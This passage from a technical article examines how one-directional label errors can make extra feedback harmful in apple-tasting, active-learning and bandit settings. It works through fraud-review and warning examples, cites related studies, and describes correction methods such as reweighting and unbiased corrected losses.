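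Raman and colleagues prove that these cases are typical. When one of the learner's possible rules is perfect, the best learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds, on the least favourable sequence, stays bounded, grows like √T or grows like T. The √T rate does not occur with full feedback. A learner that makes √T mistakes in T rounds still improves, because its share of wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as T grows. Helmbold and colleagues achieved this by having the learner randomly taste some of the apples it expected to be rotten, less and less often over time.

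Bank lending has the same structure, since a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) shows how a bank that always acts on its current best estimate can go wrong permanently. In one example, a group makes up a tenth of applicants and shares no features with the others, so the bank learns nothing about it from other loans. Lending to this group is worthwhile, but its expected return exceeds the bank's cut-off by only a small amount τ. The bank starts with n past loans to the group, and τ is no more than 1/√n, in units where the random variation in returns has a standard deviation of 1. For a linear model, the bank's first estimate then has at least a 16% chance of falling below the cut-off. If it does, the bank stops lending to the group, receives no more labels about it and never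 corrects its estimate. The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty, so the bank lends whenever the group might plausibly be worth it. The total loss then grows only like √T. The benefit varied in their experiments on standard data sets. On the Bank data set, the loss fell from 164 to 75 at one cut-off and from 208 to 137 at another, while on Adult it fell from 239 to 145 and from 135 to 130. Not every departure from the greedy approach helps. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filtering by D. Sculley in which the random tasting of Helmbold and colleagues did worse than acting on the current estimate.

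These remedies work by collecting more labels, especially for cases the learner would otherwise reject. In the fraud stream, the same step can harm the learner. Suppose the company could review only the payments it allowed. A learner that started with four and two for both kinds of payment would block them all, get no labels and keep blocking them. That would be right for the 70% kind and wrong for the 10% kind. Labelling at random would correct the decision about the 10% kind, as it would for the bank, but it would also let in the reports that reverse the correct decision about the 70% kind.

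Raman and colleagues prove a guarantee for apple tasting with noisy labels, but it does not resolve this. In the agnostic setting, in which no rule has to be perfect, it limits the learner's regret to 3√(L × T × log T), where L measures how rich the set of rules is. This regret compares the learner with the rule that best fits the labels it could have seen. If those labels come from the fraud reviewer, the best-fitting rule for the 70% kind is to allow everything, so a learner could meet the guarantee and still be wrong in 70% of its decisions.

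### Asking about the uncertain cases

A company that pays for each label may prefer to choose the cases that seem most informative. A common way to do this is uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases whose predicted probability is closest to one half. These cases can also be the hardest for the reviewer, so uncertainty sampling might collect more wrong labels than random sampling.

To test this, Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared the two methods on three public data sets about breast tumours, banknotes and gamma-ray signals. In each run, a logistic regression started with 20 labels known to be correct and requested more, five at a time, until it had 120. Uy corrupted up to 30% of the labels, on average, in one of two ways. Either every label had the same chance of being wrong, or the chance rose with the difficulty of the case but stayed below 45%. Each comparison used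 100 pairs of runs. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, averaged over the learning curve.

With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three data sets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tumour data, errors concentrated on difficult cases reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did at the six error rates from 2.5% to 20%. The other two data sets showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of error. Even with 30% of labels wrong, random sampling did not come out ahead on any of the three data sets on average over the learning curve. On the tumour data at that rate, however, the advantage of uncertainty sampling had disappeared by the last label.

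Uy then tested whether errors near the boundary do more damage than the same number of errors elsewhere. In a control experiment, uncertainty sampling received about the same share of wrong labels as before, but spread at random over the cases. Errors near the boundary were not reliably more harmful than random ones on any of the data sets. On the gamma-ray data, they did less harm at two error rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points.

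The ranking of the two methods also depended on the measure. On the gamma-ray data with correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised final balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But when Uy set the threshold so that only 1% of background events passed as signals, uncertainty sampling's detection rate for real signals was 3.2 points lower, and at 10% it was 9.2 points lower. So a learner's decisions can improve at one threshold and get worse at another.

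These results come from one independent researcher, one type of model and artificial errors. They are also weak evidence about the fraud reviewer, because neither kind of error in the experiment depended on the true class, and no label was more likely to be wrong than right. In the mixed fraud stream, uncertainty sampling could do worse than random sampling. As labels accumulate, the learner's estimate settles near 6% for the 10% kind and near 42% for the 70% kind. The second estimate is much closer to one half, so uncertainty sampling would request most of its labels for the kind of payment where labels are harmful.

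### Learning curves that get worse

Learning curves can also get worse when every label is correct, but the causes differ from that of the harm in the fraud stream.

Peaking, in which the error rises only temporarily, comes from instability. The classic case is a linear classifier fitted by least squares when it has about as many examples as features. The learner has to divide by quantities that are close to zero and can be estimated only roughly, so small errors in them produce large errors in the rule. With more examples, the estimates become steadier and the error falls. Loog and Viering point out that peaking can occur even when the best possible rule is among those the learner can choose. The fraud learner only compares two counts, so it has no unstable stage, and its error does not come back down.

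Another kind of rise can affect learners that only minimise their average loss on the training examples (empirical risk minimisation). Loog and colleagues prove that this can happen to linear rules with three common losses, at any number of examples, even though the learner is judged by the same loss it minimises. Their proofs use data in which a small share of the points lie far from the rest. For example, suppose a rule multiplies an input by a single weight and should always output 1. Nearly all inputs are 0.1, for which the right weight is 10, but one in a thousand is 1, for which the right weight is 1.

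With the squared loss, the calculated expected loss is 0.082 after one example, 0.095 after 100 and 0.079 after 1,000. A small sample usually contains no rare input, so the learner picks a weight that suits nearly every case. A somewhat larger sample is more likely to contain one, and because the rare input is large, it pulls the weight much too far. By 1,000 examples, there are enough common inputs to balance that pull. Here too the loss recovers, unlike the fraud learner's error.

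The fraud stream is most like dipping, the lasting kind of decline. According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires that the best rule is missing from the learner's options and that the learner optimises something other than the measure used to score it. The fraud learner meets the second condition, since it optimises agreement with the reviewer but is scored against the truth. It doesn't meet the first, because blocking, the right decision, is one of its two options.

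The effect more closely resembles negative transfer, which Loog and Viering also count as a form of dipping. In negative transfer, a learner trains partly on data from a different source, and the more of that data it has, the worse it does on its actual task. The reviewer's records are in effect data from a different source, where 42% of these payments are fraudulent instead of 70%. On the equally split stream, the learner even follows the full dipping pattern, improving at first and then getting worse, and more labels never reverse the decline.

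I. J. Good's principle of total evidence (1967) states, roughly, that a decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, with a correct model of how the observations arise, gets the highest expected utility by using all the available observations. The fraud learner updates by Bayes' rule, but its model is incorrect because it treats every recorded label as true. The theorem therefore does not rule out that more feedback can harm the learner.

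The theorem also applies only to the average over all the problems that the starting belief allows, so a learner can still get worse on a particular problem. Loog and Viering give the example of a fair coin and a learner that initially considers every bias equally likely. Its first prediction, 50% heads, is exactly right. After one toss it predicts either one third or two thirds, and its expected logarithmic loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75 before eventually falling. The small dip in the fraud stream with correct labels has the same cause.

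One general remedy for error that rises with more training data is to keep the old model unless a new one, trained on more data, does significantly better on held-out examples. Loog and Viering describe a version that works with any classifier and, with high probability, prevents its error rate from rising. But it relies on correct held-out labels. With the fraud reviewer's labels, allowing everything would score better, so the method would make the harmful switch.

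Bad curves are a minority on real tasks. The table shows the shares Yan and colleagues found on their 72 most carefully chosen data sets, with three ways of preparing the features.

| Shape of the learning curve | Features unscaled | Scaled to a fixed range | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rises somewhere | 9.9% | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| Curve bends the wrong way | 11.5% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| Either of these | 14.9% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
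| Peaking | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Dipping | 6.1% | 8.5% | 6.3% |

Yan and colleagues counted a curve as badly behaved only if the fault was statistically significant over 25 repetitions. Their test can produce up to 5% false positives, so the figures for peaking might be due to chance, and those for dipping are only a little above 5%. With a less strict correction for multiple tests, the share of badly behaved curves rose to 19%. A curve that seems to dip might also recover with more data than the data set contains. Yan and colleagues ran the learners with default settings and leave open whether tuning would remove the problem. They did not vary the accuracy of the labels, so their results can't show how often wrong labels cause a dip.

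### Experiments that vary the number of faulty labels

A brief search found no published experiment that varies the labelling rate while the errors run mainly in one direction, so the stream results above rest on calculation alone. Several experiments vary the number of faulty labels, but in these the correct label remains the most common despite the errors, and adding labels helps the learner.

*Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), for example, studies how to learn a measure of distance between examples. In one test, about half the labels were wrong, and a model trained on 15,000 examples reached only 65% accuracy on the true labels. In a second test, with the error rate fixed at 45%, a model trained on 200,000 examples reached about 97%. The second model used the right mathematical form for the noise, but the fraud learner does not, because it treats every label as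 true.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a neural network can learn to classify accurately despite wrong labels if it has enough examples. In a two-class problem with 25% of labels wrong, a network trained on few examples memorised them all, including the errors, and classified about 75% of clean test cases correctly. As the number of examples grew, it could no longer fit the errors. Its accuracy on the training labels fell to 75%, and its accuracy on clean test cases approached 100%. The network would have seemed to be getting worse if judged only by the training labels, though it was improving. The opposite happens to the fraud learner.

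Label errors can still make each additional label less useful. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022), each training label had a 5% chance of being replaced by one of eight wrong labels, chosen at random. The learner's error fell more slowly as the training set grew, and it needed disproportionately more images to make up for the wrong labels.

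Other studies vary how often the feedback is wrong but not how much of it there is. A robot in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) fully learned its tasks from a teacher's approval or disapproval as long as the teacher was wrong less than half the time. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, studied 292 people who chose repeatedly between two options, one paying off 75% of the time and the other 25%. Whenever these rates were swapped, people at first followed the latest feedback too closely, but nearly all settled on the better option again, after about ten choices on average. They could recover because the better option still paid off more often.

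An experiment on the fraud problem would have to remove that advantage. It would need cases that look alike but have different true labels, and a reviewer who misses enough positives to make the wrong decision look better. The experimenters would then vary only the share of cases labelled, and score the learner on clean labels. If they used pictures with one clear answer each, or spread the errors evenly over the classes, more data would probably help as usual.

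## When does the harm carry over to a bandit, which chooses between actions?

Errors that affect every action in the same way do not mislead a bandit, because it only needs to find the best action. Suppose the payments company can warn a customer about a suspicious payment either by phone or in its app, and a warning succeeds if the customer cancels the payment. The phone warning actually succeeds 70% of the time and the app warning 50%. The company fails to record 40% of the successes of each warning and never records a success that did not happen, so the recorded rates are 42% and 30%. The phone warning still looks better, and a learner that tries both will eventually prefer it. The learner will need more labels to get there, because the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12.

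The same error rates reversed the decision about the 70% kind of payment because the threshold stayed fixed at one half. Here the errors lower both sides of the comparison.

### Why uniform errors keep the order

Write μ for the true success rate of an action. As before, its recorded rate is α + Jμ. If α and J are the same for all actions, the recorded rates of two actions differ by

J × (μ₁ − μ₂),

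which has the same sign as the true difference whenever J is above zero. The argument works for any number of actions and for errors in either direction. (Group-normalised training of language models, which scores each answer against others to the same question, relies on the same property.)

The learner's expected regret measured in recorded rewards is also J times its true regret, so dividing a guarantee for the recorded rewards by J gives a guarantee for the true ones. *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) uses this step for a bandit whose losses are all 0 or 1 and may be chosen by an adversary. Each label is wrong with the same probability p for every action, so J = 1 − 2p. With K actions and T rounds, the best achievable regret is of order √(TK)/J, up to logarithmic factors, and achieving it does not require knowing p. The paper assumes symmetric errors,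 but the step also works for one-directional errors with the same rates for every action.

*Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) allows the two error rates to differ. In one of its examples, online advertising, a click is good evidence of interest, but a missing click can mean either that the user did not like the advertisement or that the network lost the signal. The paper's regret bound has a term 2 log T / (ΔJ²) for each inferior action, where Δ is the gap between that action's true success rate and the best action's. The factor is 1/J² because this gap is fixed, while Resler and Mansour's bound covers the least favourable gap for each T. With J at 0.6, the bound is 2.8 times as large as with correct labels. Gajane et al.'s sharper formula gives almost the same ratio for the two warnings, with regret growing like 6.5 log T instead of 2.3 log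 T.

### When one action's successes go missing

Now suppose the app logs every success, while the company still misses 40% of the phone warning's successes. The recorded rates are 42% for the phone and 50% for the app, so the worse warning looks better. This happens even though J is positive for both actions, at 0.6 for the phone and 1 for the app, and 86% of the labels are correct if the company uses the warnings equally often. The ranking can reverse because the two actions no longer have the same α and J.

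The order reverses at a miss rate of 29%, as it did in the fraud decision. Errors on the app warning can partly offset this. If the company also missed 20% of the warning's successes, the recorded rates would be 42% and 40%, and the order would be narrowly right again. In this case, making the records of one action less accurate would improve the decision.

A learner tries each warning m times, then commits to the one with more recorded successes, tossing a coin if they tie. The table gives the calculated probability that it commits to the phone warning, the better one.

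| Labels per action (m) | Correct labels | 40% missed for both | 40% missed for phone only | Later success rate, phone only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the true success rate of the warnings sent after the learner commits, when the errors affect only the phone. A company that chose between the warnings by tossing a coin would get 0.60. Each further batch of labels moves the learner's rate closer to 0.50, the rate of the worse warning.

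Most bandit algorithms never settle on one action for good, but this does not protect them from asymmetric label errors. In every round, an upper-confidence-bound rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's average recorded reward and takes the action with the highest total. The margin is commonly √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the learner has tried the action. A neglected action keeps a wide margin, so the learner returns to it now and then. This corrects an unlucky start, as when the bank stopped lending to a group after a few bad loans. But each return to the phone warning adds another label from a source that reports success 42% of the time, which narrows the margin around the wrong figure.

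With correct labels, the rule has low regret because it takes an inferior action only about log T times in T rounds. Here the better action, the phone warning, looks inferior. The learner sends it only about log T times, up to a constant, and sends the app warning in all other rounds. It loses 0.2 successes in each of those rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The next table estimates the regret by ignoring chance and finding the split at which the two scores are equal.

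| Rounds | Correct labels | 40% missed for both | 40% missed for phone only | Coin toss every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 | 43 | 140 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 62 | 136 | 1,770 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 252 | 19,500 | 10,000 |

The labelling rate matters here, as it did in the stream. Suppose the learner gets labels in a random subset of 10,000 rounds and counts only those rounds in its margins. By the same approximation, its regret is 1,000 without labels, when it chooses by coin toss, and rises to about 1,180 with labels in 1% of rounds, 1,430 at 10% and 1,770 at 100%.

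### What the regret bounds assume about the errors

A learner that is given the error rates can correct for them. Gajane and colleagues' algorithms allow a different pair of error rates for each action and convert each recorded rate back to a true one, so a recorded 42% for the phone warning becomes 42/0.6, or 70%. The leading term in their regret formula depends on the label errors for the inferior actions, not on those for the best action. For the two warnings, this term is 2.3 log T, the same as if every label were correct. The learner soon sends the phone warning most of the time, so it gets plenty of labels for that warning, even though some are wrong. It gets few labels for the app warning, but those are correct.

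Even symmetric errors can make the problem impossible if the learner doesn't know the error rates. In a second model, Resler and Mansour let the error rate vary by action and round, between 0 and 1/2. A learner that sees each rate can ignore the noisiest labels and keep its regret to about T^(2/3) × K^(1/3). If the rates are hidden, regret grows in proportion to T for every algorithm.

The proof in the paper's conference version (Resler and Mansour, 2019) uses two actions. The better one causes a loss in a quarter of rounds, whatever the error rate. The worse one causes a loss in half of rounds, those where its label's error rate is above a quarter. Both have a recorded loss in 3/8 of rounds, so the learner cannot tell them apart, however much feedback it gets.

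The example is relevant to one-directional errors because its errors are symmetric in every round but lopsided on average, since their rate is related to the truth. The worse action has losses only when labels are unreliable, so on average the records omit 3/8 of its losses and show a false loss in 1/8 of its other rounds. For the better action, both rates are 1/4. J is one half for both actions, but α differs, and that hides the difference between the actions.

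*Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026) gives a more general bound that covers rewards with any kind of bias. When an upper-confidence-bound algorithm learns from observations whose averages can be off by up to ε, the bound on its regret includes an extra term of order εT. For the phone warning, ε is 0.28. The bound is a worst case, since a bias of the same size does little harm when it affects all actions equally.

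Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, study a learner that sees evaluations biased by the group to which an action belongs. It has to estimate the bias as well as the rewards. Their algorithm does both, and in the worst case its regret grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is faster than the √T of an ordinary bandit but still much slower than T. In some problems of this kind the bias adds no difficulty at all. (Corruption-robust bandits, a subject of the next section, instead limit the total amount of false feedback.)

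The learner's own choices can also make error rates start to differ. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model a company whose hiring committee favours people like its members. Each action is a hire from a particular group. The committee's average rating of a group is the group's true value multiplied by a weight, which rises with the group's share of past hires. In one version of the model, the errors are one-directional, and the committee sees each success only with a probability equal to the weight.

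Faw and colleagues prove that an upper-confidence-bound rule can have linear regret here. They also simulated two groups with true success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, weighting each group by its share of past hires. By a short calculation, the worse group looks better once it makes up more than 60% of past hires. In each 20,000-round run, the better group started with the equivalent of 10 past hires and the worse one with between 1 and 200. When the worse group started well ahead, the upper-confidence-bound rule and two randomised algorithms all tended to choose it more than half the time. They sometimes did so even when the better group started ahead.

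Their remedy is to hire from the groups in turn and drop a group only when its average rating falls clearly behind. Taking turns keeps the shares, and therefore the weights, nearly equal. The errors are then almost uniform, which preserves the order. Regret grows only like log T, even if the learner doesn't know how the weights work. Taking turns would not help with the phone warning, because the company misses 40% of its successes however often it sends the warning.

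### Comparison with a fixed alternative

A single faulty source of labels can also cause harm if it affects only one of the options being compared. Suppose the company is deciding whether to replace an old warning with the phone warning. An audit showed that the old one succeeds 50% of the time, so the learner needs labels only for the phone warning. The phone warning's recorded success rate of 42% is below 50%, so the learner keeps the old warning.

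This is the fraud example again, with the known value in place of the threshold of one half. The wrong choice becomes likely sooner than with two uncertain actions, because chance affects only one action's estimate. The learner picks the phone warning with probability 0.31 after 10 labels and 0.05 after 100, compared with 0.36 and 0.13 when both actions were uncertain.

A common case is a system that can act or decline to act. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a language model that can answer a question or reply "I don't know". In each round, the learner chooses one of 1,000 confidence thresholds, and the system answers if the model's confidence reaches that threshold. Users give feedback only on answers they receive. The learner aims to keep the share of given answers that are wrong at or below a target.

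To test the method, they corrupted the feedback on 30,000 questions in three ways, with a target of 20%. They flipped labels in both directions, marked correct answers as wrong (false negatives), or marked wrong answers as correct (false positives). The table shows the share of given answers that were wrong according to the original labels. Another model produced those labels, and it agreed with human annotators on about 92% of a separate set of answers.

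| Model and type of error | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, symmetric | 18.1% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4, false negatives | 18.1% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4, false positives | 18.1% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, symmetric | 19.9% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false negatives | 19.9% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false positives | 19.9% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 22.3% |

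The results for Llama are as expected. False negatives make answers look worse than they are, so the learner becomes more cautious and the error rate falls, while false positives make it less cautious. For GPT-5.4, however, false negatives raised the error rate more than false positives did.

A likely reason is that 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers shared the highest possible confidence score, and 14.8% of these were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so the system must give all of them or none. Lee, Jung and Park explain that even with clean labels, a target below 14.8% pushes the learner towards never answering. The error rate is then calculated from the few answers it does give, and can be high. False negatives could have the same effect at the 20% target. They would raise the apparent error rate of the tied answers to 19% at a flip rate of 5%, 23% at 10% and 32% at 20%, and the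 measured error rate starts to rise between flip rates of 5% and 10%. If this is right, the learner withheld a large group of answers that truly met the target, just as the company kept its old warning. The comparison gives only the error rate among answers, so it doesn't show how many good answers the system withheld.

The study also varied how much feedback the learner got in each round. With 20% false negatives on Llama's answers, the error rate was 34.0% for a learner that updated only the threshold it had used. It was 18.3% for the main method, which also updates every other threshold that would have led to the same decision, and 15.5% for a learner that got labels even for withheld answers. The error rate fell as feedback increased, but this is weak evidence that more feedback was beneficial, because false negatives push a learner to withhold answers, and a learner that gives fewer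 answers can also give fewer wrong ones.

### Feedback that is right about cases and wrong about actions

A company that checks its feedback by comparing recorded and true labels on a sample of cases can miss a reversed ranking. If it sends the two warnings equally often, the correlation between recorded and true success is +0.75, even though the worse warning ranks first in the records. The correlation is high because, for either warning, a recorded success is strong evidence of a true one. It hardly reflects the error in how the two warnings compare.

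Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*. They work on marketing messages, where the outcome that matters, such as a purchase, comes weeks later, so companies train bandits on a quicker signal, called a proxy. In the simulation, the proxy was the true outcome plus random noise and a bonus that depended on the message, with the largest bonus going to the worst message. The rank correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77 across individual cases but −1.0 across the average results of the five messages. A policy that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than choosing at random and 67% worse than always sending the best message. When the better messages got the larger bonuses instead, the correlation across cases was almost the same, at +0.80, but the policy found the best message.

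They got a similar reversal on real data about forest types without adding any bonus. The actions were seven possible labels for a plot of land, the reward was 1 for the correct label, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence. They then gave rare forest types more weight in training, a common remedy for unbalanced data. Without the extra weight, the policy based on the proxy was 50% more accurate than always choosing the most common label. At the second of four increasing levels, it was 27% less accurate than that baseline, and at the fourth it was 83% less accurate.

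Lee, Dash and colleagues recommend checking the correlation between the average proxy and the average outcome of each action. This is a better test, but it also detected the harm late on the forest data. At the second level, where the policy was already doing harm, the correlation over actions was still +0.21. It turned negative at the third level, where the correlation over cases was still slightly positive, and reached −0.82 at the fourth.

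They also found a reversal in a real push-notification system. A same-day signal agreed with later purchases or bookings for individual users, but across the five messages the correlation was about −0.8. That figure is very uncertain with so few messages, and they present it only as a warning sign.

They also varied the amount of feedback, but only for proxies that ranked the actions correctly. In one simulation, two rewards had the same best policy, but the learner saw one in every round and the other in 10% of rounds. After 18,000 rounds, the true value of its policy was 0.737 with the frequent reward and 0.690 with the rare one. Random choice gives 0.641, and the best policy gives 0.768. More feedback helped, as the order-preservation argument predicts. With a proxy that reverses the ranking, the frequent reward should instead lead the learner to the wrong action sooner. This experiment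 is still missing for bandits, but it would be simple to run with their simulator.

### Bandits that pay for each observation

When labels cost money, the learner must decide when to stop buying them. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) studies a bandit that can pay a cost c in any round to see its reward, as when a company pays a person to judge a chatbot's reply. The paper begins with the choice faced by the company with the old warning, between one uncertain action and an alternative of known value.

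If the true gap is Δ and the learner accepts a probability δ of error, it needs at most about 8 ln(2T/δ)/Δ² labels to tell which option is better. Choosing wrongly for all T rounds costs TΔ. Buying enough labels to be sure is therefore certain to pay only if

Δ³ > 8c × ln(2T/δ) / T.

For smaller gaps, risking the wrong choice can cost less than buying more labels. Tucker and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret including the cost of labels grows at least in proportion to c^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

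They also give a recipe that works with many ordinary bandit algorithms. The algorithm buys a label in every round until it has a number proportional to (T/c)^(2/3), then continues without buying more. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm's average regret after the last label is no higher than its average regret up to that point, which they say essentially means that "average regret does not get worse with more labels". This is natural when each observation is the true reward, since a label can then be too expensive but is not systematically misleading. The assumption fails for the two warnings when the company misses only the phone's successes. There, the average regret of the upper-confidence-bound rule rises from 0.14 per round over the first 1,000 rounds to 0.18 over 10,000.

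The stopping rule for one uncertain action fails in a similar way. Suppose the company has 10,000 rounds, accepts a 5% probability of error and pays 0.01 per label, where 1 is the value of a successful warning. With correct labels, the phone warning appears better than the old one by 0.20. The learner stops after about 645 labels, which cost 6.5, and keeps the phone warning. With 40% of successes missing, the old warning appears better by 0.08, and a smaller gap takes more labels to confirm. The learner buys about 4,030 labels for 40, then switches to the old warning for the remaining 5,970 rounds and loses another 1,190. A company that bought no labels and chose a warning by coin toss would lose less, 1,000 on average.

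## Which learning algorithms withstand one-directional errors?

A learner that knows the reviewer's error rates can correct for them, and more labels then improve its decisions again. Without the rates, it can still rank payments by risk if the errors are uniform, but it can't always tell at what level of risk to start blocking them. Many algorithms known for tolerating wrong labels don't help with the fraud reviewer's errors, because they protect against symmetric errors, a small number of errors, or errors in cases that have one clear answer.

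### Moving the cut

A kind of payment with fraud rate η has a recorded frequency of α + Jη, so a true rate of one half appears in the records as

α + J/2 = (1 + α − β)/2.

For the fraud reviewer, this cutoff is 0.3. A learner that blocks above 0.3 instead of 0.5 correctly blocks the kind with a 70% fraud rate, which is recorded as fraud 42% of the time, and correctly allows the kind with a 10% rate, which is recorded as fraud 6% of the time. The formula uses just the difference between β and α, so the company needs to know each rate separately only if the two mistakes have different costs. When the best rule is to block above a true rate of c, the cutoff for recorded frequencies is α + Jc.

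The estimated error rates don't have to be exact. If the company knows α is zero but has to guess β, any guess between 0.16 and 0.88 gives the right decision for both kinds of payment. The guess has to be more accurate for kinds of payment whose fraud rate is closer to one half. For example, the learner would wrongly block a kind that is 45% fraudulent if the company guessed that β was above 0.46.

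In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues build the same correction into training by weighting the two recorded classes differently. With the cut at 0.3, a recorded fraud gets a weight of 0.7 and a payment recorded as legitimate gets 0.3. In 100 transactions, the 42 reported frauds count for 29.4 in favour of blocking, and the other 58 records count for 17.4 in favour of allowing. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a rule's weighted disagreement with the recorded labels equals J/2 times its true error rate, plus a constant. The rule with the fewest true errors therefore has the lowest weighted disagreement.

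They suggest that a company can do without the error rates by trying several weights and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. The held-out labels in their experiments were noisy too. This method would not work in the fraud example, where the reviewer's held-out labels favour the wrong decision, so the company would need clean held-out labels.

A learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can instead include α and β in its model of how labels arise. The model is then correct, so Good's principle of total evidence applies again. Averaged over the learner's starting belief, extra labels can't lower its expected performance.

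### Correcting each label

Since the average recorded label is α + J × (true label), the learner can also undo the errors label by label, by replacing each recorded label with

(recorded label − α) / J.

With the fraud reviewer, a reported fraud counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, and a payment recorded as legitimate counts as 0. The average over many labels is 0.42/0.6 = 0.70, the true fraud rate.

The corrected labels are right on average but more variable than correct ones. A recorded label has a variance of 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244, and dividing the label by 0.6 divides the variance by 0.36, which gives 0.677. A correct label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. To estimate the fraud rate equally well, the learner therefore needs about 3.2 times as many labels from the reviewer as correct labels. If the reviewer missed 80% of frauds, the learner would need about 14 times as many.

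For each label in the stream, the learner should add the corrected label to the fraud count and one minus the corrected label to the legitimate count. The counts for the 70% kind then grow by 0.7 and 0.3 per label on average, so a learner that starts out blocking this kind keeps blocking it on the average path. It switches to allowing the 10% kind after 2.5 labels, compared with 2.3 before the correction. When the stream is divided equally between the two kinds, the learner's accuracy approaches 80% as labels accumulate, compared with 60% before the correction.

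The same idea extends to learners that minimise a loss. Write ℓ(t, 1) for the loss of a prediction t when the true label is positive, and ℓ(t, 0) when it is negative. Natarajan and colleagues look for corrected losses m(t, 1) and m(t, 0), for use with the recorded label, that equal the true loss on average. A true positive has the recorded label 1 with probability 1 − β and 0 with probability β. A true negative has the recorded label 1 with probability α and 0 with probability 1 − α. The corrected losses must therefore satisfy

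(1 − β) m(t, 1) + β m(t, 0) = ℓ(t, 1),

α m(t, 1) + (1 − α) m(t, 0) = ℓ(t, 0).

Solving these two equations gives

m(t, 1) = [(1 − α) ℓ(t, 1) − β ℓ(t, 0)] / J,

m(t, 0) = [(1 − β) ℓ(t, 0) − α ℓ(t, 1)] / J.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If a rule blocks everything, each payment recorded as legitimate has a corrected loss of 1, and each reported fraud has a corrected loss of −0.4/0.6, or −2/3. In 100 transactions the total is 58 − 42 × 2/3 = 30, which is the true number of mistakes, because the negative losses on the 42 reported frauds cancel the losses on the 28 missed ones. If a rule allows everything, the total is 42 × 1.67 = 70, which is also correct.

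If the error rates are known, the learner's loss on the true labels approaches the lowest that any of its rules can achieve. This holds however the classes overlap, so it covers the fraud example. Natarajan and colleagues also prove a version for streams, in which an adversary may choose the cases. For a linear rule of bounded size, the regret bound grows as √n over n rounds, and label errors multiply the bound by (1 + |α − β|)/J, which is 2.3 for the fraud reviewer.

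The corrected loss is easy to minimise only if it is convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that it stays convex when the original loss is convex and has the same curvature for both labels, as the logistic and squared losses do. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, doesn't meet this condition, so its corrected version needs an approximation.

For many losses, the correction is even simpler. Patrini and colleagues show that with a linear rule and a loss such as the logistic loss, the labels affect training only through the average of label × features. If the labels are +1 and −1, the learner can replace each recorded label with (recorded label + β − α)/J in that average and leave the rest of training almost unchanged.

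Weighting examples and correcting the loss can give different results when the learner is restricted to certain rules. In Long and Servedio's four-point problem, suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the errors run only from positive to negative. The weights are then 0.55 and 0.45, and by calculation the resulting rule misclassifies two of the four examples, as the rule from ordinary logistic training did. The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average, and for any fixed limit on the size of the linear rule, the rule that minimizes it classifies all four correctly.

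Natarajan and colleagues compared the methods on six standard data sets. The table shows accuracy on true labels when 30% of positives and 10% of negatives had the wrong training label. The three rival methods did not use error rates.

| Data set | Share of the larger class | Corrected logistic loss | Weighted support vector machine | Best of three rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.7% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
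| Diabetes | 65.1% | 75.5% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Thyroid | 69.8% | 80.3% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| German credit | 70.0% | 71.4% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| Heart | 55.6% | 84.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| Image | 57.0% | 82.6% | 89.3% | 89.6% |

The corrected loss did best on four of the six datasets, but on breast cancer and German credit it was about as accurate as always choosing the larger class. The weighted method barely beat that baseline on diabetes and heart. It did almost as badly on those two datasets with 20% symmetric errors, so the direction of the errors was probably not the main cause of its poor results.

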